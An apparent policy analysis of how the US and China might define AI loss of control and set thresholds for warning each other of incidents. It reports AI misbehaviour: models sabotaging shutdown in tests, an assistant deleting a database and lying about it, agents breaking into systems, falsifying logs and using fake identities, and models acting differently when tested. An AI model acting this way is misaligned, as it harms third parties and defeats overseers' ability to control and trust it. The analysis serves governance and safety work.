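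Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, while Americans argue about whether it could wipe out humanity. Both governments could therefore agree on what an escaped agent had done, while Beijing might see it as a breach of the rules and Washington as an early sign of catastrophe.

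### Borrowing from the law of war

Li also suggests two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an organised armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. The stricter "effective control" test applies to particular acts and, Li says, requires proof that the state gave direct orders for them.

International courts developed both tests to decide when a state must answer for fighters who are not its own soldiers. The International Court of Justice used effective control in 1986, when it declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred overall control in 1999. (Li's version of effective control is a little too strict, because the court in 1986 asked about control of the operations in which the abuses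 took place, and did not insist on an order for each abuse.)

Li thinks both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group. The analogy makes some sense because a militia and an AI agent can both receive a goal and resources from someone else and then choose how to reach that goal.

But the legal tests determine who is responsible, whereas loss of control is about whether anybody can still stop the system. If Country A's intelligence service orders an agent to attack a hospital and then cannot call the agent back, A is responsible for the attack and has also lost control.

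Effective control fits software especially poorly. An agent's operator typically sets a task, and the agent takes hundreds of steps that nobody ordered. If responsibility required a direct order for each step, operators would escape blame for nearly everything their agents did. Overall control fits better, since a developer trains and equips its model. But the developer is usually a company, and showing that A's company controls an agent does not show that A's government does.

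The analogy would also create a bad incentive. A state that does not control a militia is generally not responsible for what the militia does. If the same rule covered software, a government that had let a dangerous agent loose could defend itself by saying it no longer controlled the agent, even though owners of dangerous machines are normally blamed for losing control of them.

If a country's own armed forces run the system, neither test is needed, because a state is responsible for its forces even when they exceed their orders. The tests are most useful when a government gives an AI tool to hackers or a militia. In that case, they apply to the people using the tool, as they always have.

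### A military crisis, and what counts as catastrophic

The American glossary has a separate term, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers two situations. In one, a design flaw or technical failure in an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. In the other, a government uses such an asset deliberately, by accident or without authorisation. Governments then have little confidence that they can tell which of their own moves will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's moves are intentional.

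In the second situation, the machine may work perfectly. For example, a drone sinks the ship its operators chose, and the two governments then misread each other's response. People still control the drone but have lost control of the crisis, so switching off the drone would not end the crisis. This term does not cover the hospital case because the agent is civilian, though that case could cause the same confusion.

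The American experts also put numbers on the worst outcomes. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would do at least one of these things:

- permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population;
- make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, though not necessarily for good.

An existential risk is defined by the same percentages, applied to the whole world. The experts cite a history of American defence planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon used similar figures to judge how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union from a nuclear attack.

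These thresholds fit accidents poorly. An event could permanently harm 250 million of China's roughly 1.4 billion people without meeting the population test, and the 60 million deaths in NTI's pandemic exercise would be less than 1% of the world's population. Thresholds this high may help analysts rank the worst outcomes, but two governments would need to talk long before an incident reached them. The definition also departs from the usual meaning of "existential", which is human extinction or something close to it, because about four-fifths of humanity could be unharmed.

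### Degrees of loss of control

Western definitions differ from one another at least as much as the two glossaries do. Stix and colleagues compare several:

- The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refer to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues think this arguably covers systems already on sale, including one that cheats on a test.
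- The International AI Safety Report's test, that there is no clear path to regaining control, would exclude the wiped database.
- A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists many kinds of conduct, such as operating beyond the intended scope, changing safety limits without permission and subverting shutdown. It comes closer to Li's first limb than to the American glossary.

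Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To set the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They wanted to grade each scenario by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They put the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion. That figure adjusts for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

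A scale like this would let an official report an incident without claiming either that it was not serious or that humanity was in danger. But little evidence supports it where governments need it most. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so none of them is a deviation, although nearly all incidents so far presumably are. The researchers also used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. They say that the boundaries are not exact and that economic impact may not be the perfect measure.

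Money is a particularly awkward way to measure harm in a hospital. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At that value, an incident could kill 100 patients and still count as a deviation if it did little other damage. The 2011 assessment used a lower limit of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so even the American government had no single threshold for Stix and colleagues to adopt. A Chinese official would have no reason to accept either figure.

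The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of damage. Its scale has five levels, and Level 0 is normal operation, with no signs of loss of control in research, testing or ordinary use. The signs include copying model weights to outside servers and bypassing a shutdown mechanism. A model that resists shutdown in a laboratory would register on this scale, but it would barely count on the Apollo scale until it did some harm. The institute's approach is probably more useful for a warning system, because officials can act before any damage occurs.

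### Why AGI is a poor boundary

Stix and colleagues found that some researchers connect loss of control with AGI or with artificial superintelligence, which usually means a system well beyond human ability. Others do not, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

In Russell's more practical version, how much damage a system can do depends partly on what people have connected it to. A mediocre agent with the passwords to a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant model with no network connection. For this reason, Stix and colleagues advise governments to look at where people use a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Officials can check all of these today without deciding whether the system is intelligent enough to count as AGI.

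Drawing the boundary at AGI would also give a government a reason to stay silent if its country's agent escaped, because admitting that the agent was AGI would show a rival how far the country's research had got. The government could say that the agent was not AGI, and nobody could prove otherwise without an agreed test.

The Trump administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes this harder. A reader who knows the technical meaning could conclude that a channel for "SI incidents" covers only machines far more intelligent than people, and that no incident so far qualifies. China's phrase, "AI incidents", avoids that misreading. The officials who negotiated the channel presumably know that SI just means AI, but their successors, or a duty officer with only the text to go by, might not.

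### Three cases under seven definitions

The table applies the definitions to three invented cases:

- **Hospital:** the version of the earlier case in which the agent finds its own way out of its test environment. Its company can still switch it off.
- **Weapons recipe:** a chatbot obeys an extremist who asks how to make a nerve agent, and he posts the answer online.
- **Shutdown:** a model in a laboratory disables the program that should turn it off. Engineers cut the power an hour later, and nobody outside comes to harm.

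The people who drafted the definitions have not ruled on these cases, so the answers are readings of their wording.

| Definition | Hospital | Weapons recipe | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| American glossary | Arguably, until the company finds out | No; misuse | Yes, for an hour |
| Li's glossary entry | Yes; the agent departs from human aims | Yes, under weapons knowledge | Yes, under both limbs |
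| Framework 2.0 | Not under its scenario of a power-seeking system | Yes, under weapons knowledge | Not clearly; the model resists but does not copy itself or seek outside resources |
| International AI Safety Report | No; the company can regain control | No; malicious use | No; engineers regained control |
| EU code of practice | Probably; nobody reliably directs the agent | Probably not | Yes |
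| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes; the agent exceeds its intended scope | Only if the chatbot broke its designers' rules | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, unless the damage passes about $1.4 billion | No; the cause is a person and not a malfunction | Deviation at most |

The answers differ between rows for all three cases. The weapons recipe is the only case where they split fairly cleanly between Chinese and Western texts. The other two depend more on how hard it must be to regain control, which Western drafters have not agreed on among themselves. A glossary that reconciled the American and Chinese definitions would still leave that question open.

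Chinese specialists disagree about how much common language the two countries need. One text from Tsinghua CISS recommends a dialogue on terminology alongside scenario exercises. An essay on the Tsinghua CISS website argues that a single framework for governing AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and that competition to define the risk is part of how governance develops.

An incident channel could probably work without a shared definition if its users reported facts instead of categories. They could state what the system did, whether a person asked for it and whether anyone can stop it. Those facts are enough to tell the three cases apart in either language, and the official who receives them can decide later whether to call the incident a loss of control.

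## What would have to happen before one government must warn another?

Even if officials agree to report facts instead of categories, they need to know which facts require them to warn the other government. The United States and China have not published a rule for this. The proposal that Scott Bessent described in September 2026 covered AI incidents with potential national security implications, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The word "potential" could cover almost any break-in by a capable AI agent, and each government would judge the implications for itself.

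A duty to warn can depend on harm that has already happened, a system's behaviour, a model's capabilities, or a government's own judgement. Most existing rules for other dangers combine at least two of these, because each has a serious weakness on its own.

### Harm that has already happened

Kyle Chan suggests a harm trigger, serious physical or economic damage. Officials can check this fairly easily, for example by finding out whether a hospital has stopped admitting patients.

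But by then the victim's government already knows about the harm. If an agent from country A shuts down a hospital in country B, B needs to know what the intruder is and whether more attacks are coming, and this information would have been more useful before the shutdown. Some harm is also hard to see. For example, a hospital may not notice that an intruder has copied its files.

Melanie Sisson suggests that leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. This test depends more on which systems an incident affects than on how much damage it does, so an agent that entered a missile force's network and broke nothing could still warrant a warning. But governments don't publish lists of such networks, and a company in California would be unlikely to recognise one from its agent's logs.

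### What the system does

Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This trigger can apply as soon as the agent gains access, before it causes any damage.

Triolo's wording is also ambiguous. As in the hospital case, the victim usually can't tell who or what is behind the intrusion. "Websites" covers a village library's page as well as a central bank's. Read literally, "in either country" would oblige the United States to tell China when an American agent broke into an American company. Triolo may not have meant that, but a negotiator would have to rule it out.

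A behaviour trigger that also covered laboratories would apply constantly, and officials would not want warnings about tests in which nobody was harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model.

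### What a model can do

A capability trigger would require a warning once a model passed a test, for example by copying itself to another computer without help. The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul were of this kind. They would have been weak triggers because a model can pass a test without an incident having occurred.

A warning could even make matters worse. If Washington told Beijing that an American model could now break into power grids, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the message was a threat. Neither government is likely to volunteer such news.

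The measurement is also less reliable than it looks, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model's developer may discover its abilities only when something goes wrong. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), OpenAI said that earlier models had encountered a weakness in their test environment but abandoned the attempt to get through, whereas agents using newer models exploited the same weakness before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

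A capability trigger makes more sense inside one country. If a company's model passed the test, its own government could require the company to report the result and contain the model better before testing it again.

### What a government judges to be dangerous

The most flexible rule would oblige a government to warn whenever it judged that another country was at risk, which can cover cases that nobody foresaw. TechSpot relays an account from unnamed sources that the United States came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, after an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the report and found that AI had generated at least part of it.

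If the account is accurate, the chatbot's wrong answer was arguably more dangerous for the two countries than any of the year's break-ins. Yet none of the other triggers would cover it, because chatbots often give wrong answers, and in this case nobody was hurt, no agent entered a network and no model showed a new ability.

A judgement rule would cover the ship, but only if Washington chose to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel by mistake. A government that prefers silence can decide that the risk is small or that it needs to investigate further. The usual definitions are loose enough to allow this. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines its subject as situations in which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an AI, with "potentially catastrophic consequences". Two governments could argue for weeks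 over what "adequately" and "potentially" mean.

*Signals in the Noise* warns that laboratories and governments may have too little incentive to monitor every model and share what they find. It recommends using public sources to monitor models, which requires no secret intelligence, legal powers or help from developers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already runs a Loss of Control Observatory that works in a similar way. Outside monitors can't force a government to warn anyone, but a government has less reason to stay silent if the news is likely to come out anyway.

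### The indications-and-warning method

The most developed attempt to make behaviour usable as a warning sign comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, and it is the method that Steven Kelly presented in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. American intelligence agencies developed "indications and warning" during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop movements, before the attack came. Applied to AI, it works as follows:

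1. **Define the threat.** The institute defines loss of control as a state in which a system has left its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.
2. **List the indicators.** These are behaviours that would be worrying if they appeared. The institute has seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.
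3. **Collect indications.** An indication is documented evidence that a system has actually shown one of these behaviours, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.
4. **Match the evidence to the list.** In the case of the coding assistant that deleted a company's database, the assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The institute counts this as deception, self-preservation and scheming.
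5. **Set a warning level.** The level depends on where the behaviour appears, how often, in what combination and with what harm.
6. **Respond as planned.** Each level should have a response that officials and companies have worked out beforehand. The institute left most of this step to later publications.

The levels above the baseline of normal operation are roughly these:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
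| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or signs that the behaviour is growing |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
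| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

The institute's distinction between indicators and indications would help two governments, because they could agree on a list of behaviours before either had to admit to an incident. The levels are harder to use. In August 2026 the institute rated a group of recent incidents at Level 2, including one in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent used fake identities to push for malicious code to be accepted. It matched that case alone to three indicators, although its table seems to assign Level 3 when one system shows two. It may have meant the criteria to apply together. If the scale's own designers can reach a debatable rating, officials in Washington and Beijing will disagree about ratings.

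The levels also describe the general state of AI, much as a terrorism threat level describes the general danger of an attack. A rise from Level 2 to Level 3 would be a good reason to meet, but no one could tell from it which network to protect.

The institute acknowledges other limits. Future systems may fail in ways that nobody has listed, be in wide use by Level 4, and act faster than people can respond. There may also be no clear starting date, without which a 24-hour deadline means little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people and later acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. People may dismiss each step as a "glitch".

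### Thresholds already in law

Governments adopted a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The text, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets several conditions:

- The accident involves a listed kind of facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel, under the control of the state or of anyone in its jurisdiction.
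- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so.
- It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that are or may be physically affected. The convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Its trigger depends on judgement as well as physical facts, because the convention sets no figure for "significance" and the country that had the accident is the first to judge it. The list of facilities doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Notification is optional for accidents outside the listed categories, according to the IAEA.

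The International Health Regulations leave more to judgement but give governments a method. States must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, according to PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. A few diseases, such as SARS and a new type of human influenza, are always notifiable. For anything else, the WHO flowchart has four questions:

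- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must notify. Otherwise it waits and reassesses when it learns more.

The weakness is that the 24 hours begin only when a government finishes its own assessment. The article that contains the duty to notify set no limit on how long that could take, and the 48-hour limit was in an annex. WHO (2023), a compilation of proposed amendments, lists proposals to put a 48-hour limit in the article itself, counted from when the national contact office receives the information. These proposals came from governments that disagree about much else. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed one wording, and Russia and Malaysia proposed another.

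The rules for AI companies are about telling regulators, not other states, but they show what legislators think an AI incident is. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

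- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for the other harms.

A break-in counts as more urgent than a death, presumably because an intruder or an escaped model could still be spreading, whereas it may take time to show that a model caused a death.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Loss of control of a frontier model and theft of a model's weights count as "critical safety incidents" only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California Assembly summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also counts. Only one part of the definition depends on behaviour alone, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to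 get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. State officials "may" send the report to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security. Because they don't have to, a report could properly stay in Sacramento, and only the federal government has a channel to Beijing. California has not yet published a count of incidents because its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

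| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | A release, or a likely one, that may matter abroad | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the IAEA |
| Health regulations | A listed disease, or two of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the company knows | EU's AI Office |
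| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | California, or a suitable authority |

None of these would work unchanged between Washington and Beijing. SB 53 and the EU code could supply a government with facts, but their definitions would have to match first.

### Which parts could governments borrow?

The most useful words in the nuclear convention are probably "is likely to occur". A similar phrase would cover an agent that has escaped but hasn't yet damaged anything. The convention also makes a state responsible for warning about private companies in its jurisdiction, which matters because companies build most frontier models. It lets a state report an "assumed or established" cause, so the state doesn't have to finish attribution before warning others. The list of facilities is less useful, because an agent can run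 on any rented computer, while a reactor stays in one place.

From the health regulations, governments could take the combination of a short compulsory list with a few questions for everything else. The list might contain an agent found in a nuclear command network and a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's reach. For other incidents, the questions might be:

- Has the system entered a network in the other country, or is it likely to?
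- Did it do so without the approval of the person running it?
- Has it damaged a service that people depend on, or could it soon do so?
- Is everyone who might stop it currently unable to?

A government would have to warn another if the answer to both questions were yes. The hospital case would qualify even if the company could switch the agent off. A criminal's attack on the hospital would also qualify, since an attack that a person approved can still cross a border and do damage.

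Experience with disease reporting suggests basing the duty to warn on questions of fact. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) applied the WHO's four questions to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. A panel of three experts then judged how each event had turned out. The answers matched the panel's view 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on whether the event was unusual, and just under 50% on whether it was serious.

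This suggests that adding the word "serious" to the US-China agreement may not settle its threshold for warning. However, one investigator applied the questions quite rigidly, and trained officials who know the context might do better.

The EU code's different deadlines and California's provision for amending a report are also worth copying. A company that can correct its first report has less reason to wait until it is sure before reporting.

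### The triggers against three incidents of 2026

The main dates in the year's best-known cases were as follows.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | July, over four and a half days | By 20 July | 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed an AI intruder. 21 July: the companies named the models |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September: OpenAI told Canberra. 23 September: Anthony Albanese told reporters |
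| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | After reviewing old test runs | 30 July: Anthropic disclosed the breaches |

The Hugging Face case meets a behaviour trigger, because the agents reached the company's live systems. It is less clear that they did the serious economic damage Chan has in mind. The models had also passed a capability threshold, though this became clear only afterwards.

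Both companies are based in the United States, so a rule about foreign victims would not have required a warning to Beijing, although Triolo's version, read literally, would have. If the victim had been in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have known on 16 July that an AI agent was behind the attack, but would not have learned whose it was for several days. A warning would have been most valuable during those days.

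According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI said on 5 August that its agents had worked together in early May to plan the break-in. If staff had noticed and understood this at the time, a rule based on behaviour could have required a warning two months before any intrusion.

SB 53 probably did not require a report, since nobody is known to have been hurt. VOA says the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, which might satisfy the law's provision on deception. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

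The **Medicare portal** case fits Triolo's trigger most closely, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's website without permission. The harm appears to have been modest, so a government using its own judgement might well have chosen not to give a warning.

But for weeks nobody could have sent the warning, because OpenAI did not know about the access. The Australian government learned of it 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for at least ten of those days, so a five-day deadline like the one in the EU code would have expired by 5 September at the latest. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery, although the California Assembly's analysis counts it from the incident. Counted from the incident, the deadline would have passed in early July, before OpenAI knew about the access.

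The American government would have had a duty to warn Australia only if a rule covered both countries and OpenAI had told Washington.

In the **Anthropic** case, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during security exercises run with an outside partner. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but somebody had left a connection open. In one exercise, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected to the test. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead.

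People can reasonably disagree about whether this was an engineering accident or a failure of the model, but a trigger based on unauthorised access applies in either case. Which governments Washington would have had to warn depends on where the three organisations and the 15 computers were, and the institute's account does not give their locations. Nobody could have issued a warning in April, because Anthropic found the breaches only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs.

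It may also be unclear which government should give the warning. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its tests, 15 by an agent using an Anthropic model and two by an agent using an OpenAI model. A British government body was running American models and had allowed internet access. If an agent had harmed somebody in a third country, either Britain or the United States could have said that the other should give the warning. The nuclear convention's phrase "jurisdiction or control" would apply first to Britain, because it ran the tests, but might cover both countries.

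According to the institute, in all these cases the agents had some route to the internet, some safety filters were off and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. It adds that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences. A less well-equipped victim might have noticed nothing. The known incidents therefore probably reflect what people can detect more than what has happened.

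### How many warnings would be real?

A trigger that catches incidents early will also catch many things that aren't incidents. An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this adds up.

Suppose that companies notice 10,000 anomalies a year, such as an agent contacting an unexpected address, and that 5 are real incidents another government should hear about. A test catches 4 of the 5 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100. If every flag led to a warning, the governments would exchange about 104 warnings a year, of which 4 would be real. Officials would get about two warnings a week, with a real one every three months or so, and would soon stop treating them as urgent.

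Real incidents are so rare that even with an error rate of 1%, which is quite good, false alarms outnumber them.

Suppose technical staff check each flagged case before anyone calls the other government, and this second check is as accurate as the first. On average, it keeps 3.2 of the 4 real incidents (80%) and only 1 of the 100 false alarms, so about three in four warnings are real. But the two checks together miss an average of 1.8 of the 5 real incidents, compared with 1 for the first check alone.

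This assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If both checks rely on the same logs, a misleading log may cause errors in both. The last row shows what happens if half the false alarms get through.

| Illustrative procedure | Real warnings a year | False alarms | Share that are real | Real incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 100 | 1 in 26 | 1 |
| Independent second check | 3.2 | 1 | About 3 in 4 | 1.8 |
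| Second check misled by half the false alarms | 3.2 | 50 | About 1 in 17 | 1.8 |

A second check helps most if it uses different evidence from the first. One check might start from the developer's records and the other from the victim's. This is awkward between rivals because the two sets of records may be in different countries, and getting the second set means contacting the other government before the check is complete.

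Anthropic's review suggests that the illustration may even be generous. It found 6 affected runs among 141,006. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms, so that even if it found all 6, only one alert in 236 would be real. (These were ordinary test runs and not anomalies, so a company could probably discard most of them first.)

In the disease study, by contrast, the WHO's questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts considered real international concerns, but also 80 of the other 129, an error rate of 62%. More than a third of the flagged events were still real, far more than one in 26, because about a quarter of the events in the sample were real. With the same error rates, the 10,000 anomalies would produce about 6,200 false alarms and 5 real warnings.

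Edelstein and colleagues think that over-reporting diseases is acceptable while there are few reports, since missing a real emergency is worse. This argument is weaker between rival governments, because a false alarm about an AI attack may sound like an accusation, while one about a disease wastes an international organisation's time.

Governments could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for asking a question than for issuing a formal warning. Similarly, according to the UK government, British health officials who strongly suspect a listed disease but lack laboratory confirmation may already discuss it with the WHO first. In the hospital case, B could ask A after a single flag whether it recognised the intruder. A's duty to issue a formal warning would begin once the company confirmed that the agent was its own.

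## Why do governments avoid describing the cases in detail?

Officials could write down the hospital case quickly, without first agreeing on what "loss of control" means. Yet neither the US nor the Chinese government has published such a case. No official has publicly explained why, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what officials and specialists have said about the talks in general. Most concern what a detailed case would reveal, who would be blamed in it and what it would oblige a government to do.

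### The fear of a trap

Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion is understandable. The United States leads in AI and restricts the chips China needs to catch up, so a proposal to limit dangerous models can look like another way of staying ahead.

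A case described in detail usually has a culprit. Officials can refer to "non-state actors" without accusing either the US or China. If they add that the terrorists downloaded a powerful model for free, the supplier may well be Chinese, since almost all of China's models are open, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). If they add that an agent escaped from a company racing to build AGI, the company is probably American. Each government can tell in advance which country's companies a case would embarrass.

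Americans are also suspicious of China. According to the Los Angeles Times, the US government came to believe that its agreements with China on trade and cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". Anyone who believes that will assume that China is hiding something when it is vague about loss of control.

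Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the first condition was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States prove its rules work on its own companies, for instance by investigating firms such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict models.

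The think tank would accept the first condition and start with a narrow definition that the two governments could widen later. It considers the second mostly met, because American states have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. It adds that Chinese open-weight models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do, because the administration exempted them from its unpublished framework for frontier models. Calling the second condition mostly met is generous, since the audits are more than a year away and a Chinese official could fairly object that outsiders can't check an unpublished framework.

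The distinction between threat and competition is hard to apply to models but much easier to apply to events. A model that finds flaws in software is a commercial product, a defensive tool and a weapon, so limiting it affects both security and competition. An AI agent out of control in a foreign hospital's computer systems, however, gives nobody a commercial advantage.

A government could also reduce suspicion by starting with a case that embarrasses its own country, since it would then be harder to accuse of setting a trap. The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese side. There is no public sign that the Americans did this.

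### What a scenario can give away

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers what Americans and Chinese can discuss without leaking secrets. Guest and Williams worry about leaking two kinds of information. One is how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capability. The other is how capable a country's systems already are, which a participant may reveal deliberately to build trust, or accidentally because the subject is hard to discuss without it.

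The second kind can harm a country in three ways:

- **A rival can adapt.** If a country is known to be strong in AI cyberdefence, its rival may invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other field.
- **A rival can learn where to strike.** If officials admit that an AI system in their power grid is unreliable, they have named a target.
- **A rival can lose its doubts.** A government that is unsure what another's military AI can do may be more cautious than one that knows.

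Even safety advice can help a competitor, because some techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, including to an army. A company that explained how it regained control of an agent might therefore give away something valuable.

But Guest and Williams list "potential pathways to catastrophic AI accidents or misuse" among the topics that carry little risk of leaks, along with red lines, lessons from national regulation and some tests of whether a model could evade oversight. This answers much of the objection, because a scenario is such a pathway, and governments can invent one without revealing whether a real model could, for example, break into a hospital's computer systems.

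The paper is about unofficial talks, so the answer is weaker for serving officials. A general who proposes a scenario about water plants may reveal a weakness, whereas a professor would reveal only a research interest. Follow-up questions are also a problem, because a spy could ask the same ones as a planner, such as "How soon would you notice the intruder?" Guest and Williams deliberately leave open how much safety a government should give up to avoid a leak.

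Some Americans favour talks partly because the Chinese side may reveal something useful. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former senior officials think even dialogue for its own sake would help American security. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talking shows Americans where China is going with AI. She asked whether they wanted to lose the ability to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to speak only in general terms.

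### Accidents, attacks and false claims

A detailed accident case could also help a government disguise an attack, because the more precisely the case describes an honest report, the easier it is to fake one. Suppose A and B agree that B will not retaliate if A promptly reports an escaped AI agent and calls it a malfunction. A's intelligence service could send an agent into B's hospital networks, copy the files it wanted and then have A's foreign ministry report a malfunction.

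Honest governments, by contrast, have trouble getting a rival to believe them. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, doubt over whether a failure was an attack could itself be destabilising in a crisis. In the hospital case, several kinds of evidence would help B tell an accident from an attack, but B has only one of them.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it | Why B might doubt it |
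|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the intrusion | What the agent opened, copied or damaged | The hospital in B | They show what happened but not who ordered it |
| The task given to the agent | Whether anyone asked it to enter the hospital | The company or its customer in A | Someone could edit or withhold the record |
| The agent's own logs | How it came to choose the hospital | The company in A | The agent may have falsified them |
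| Account and payment records | Who the customer was | The company, or whoever rents out the computers | The customer may be a front |
| Government orders | Whether A's intelligence service was behind it | A's government | A would not show them to B |

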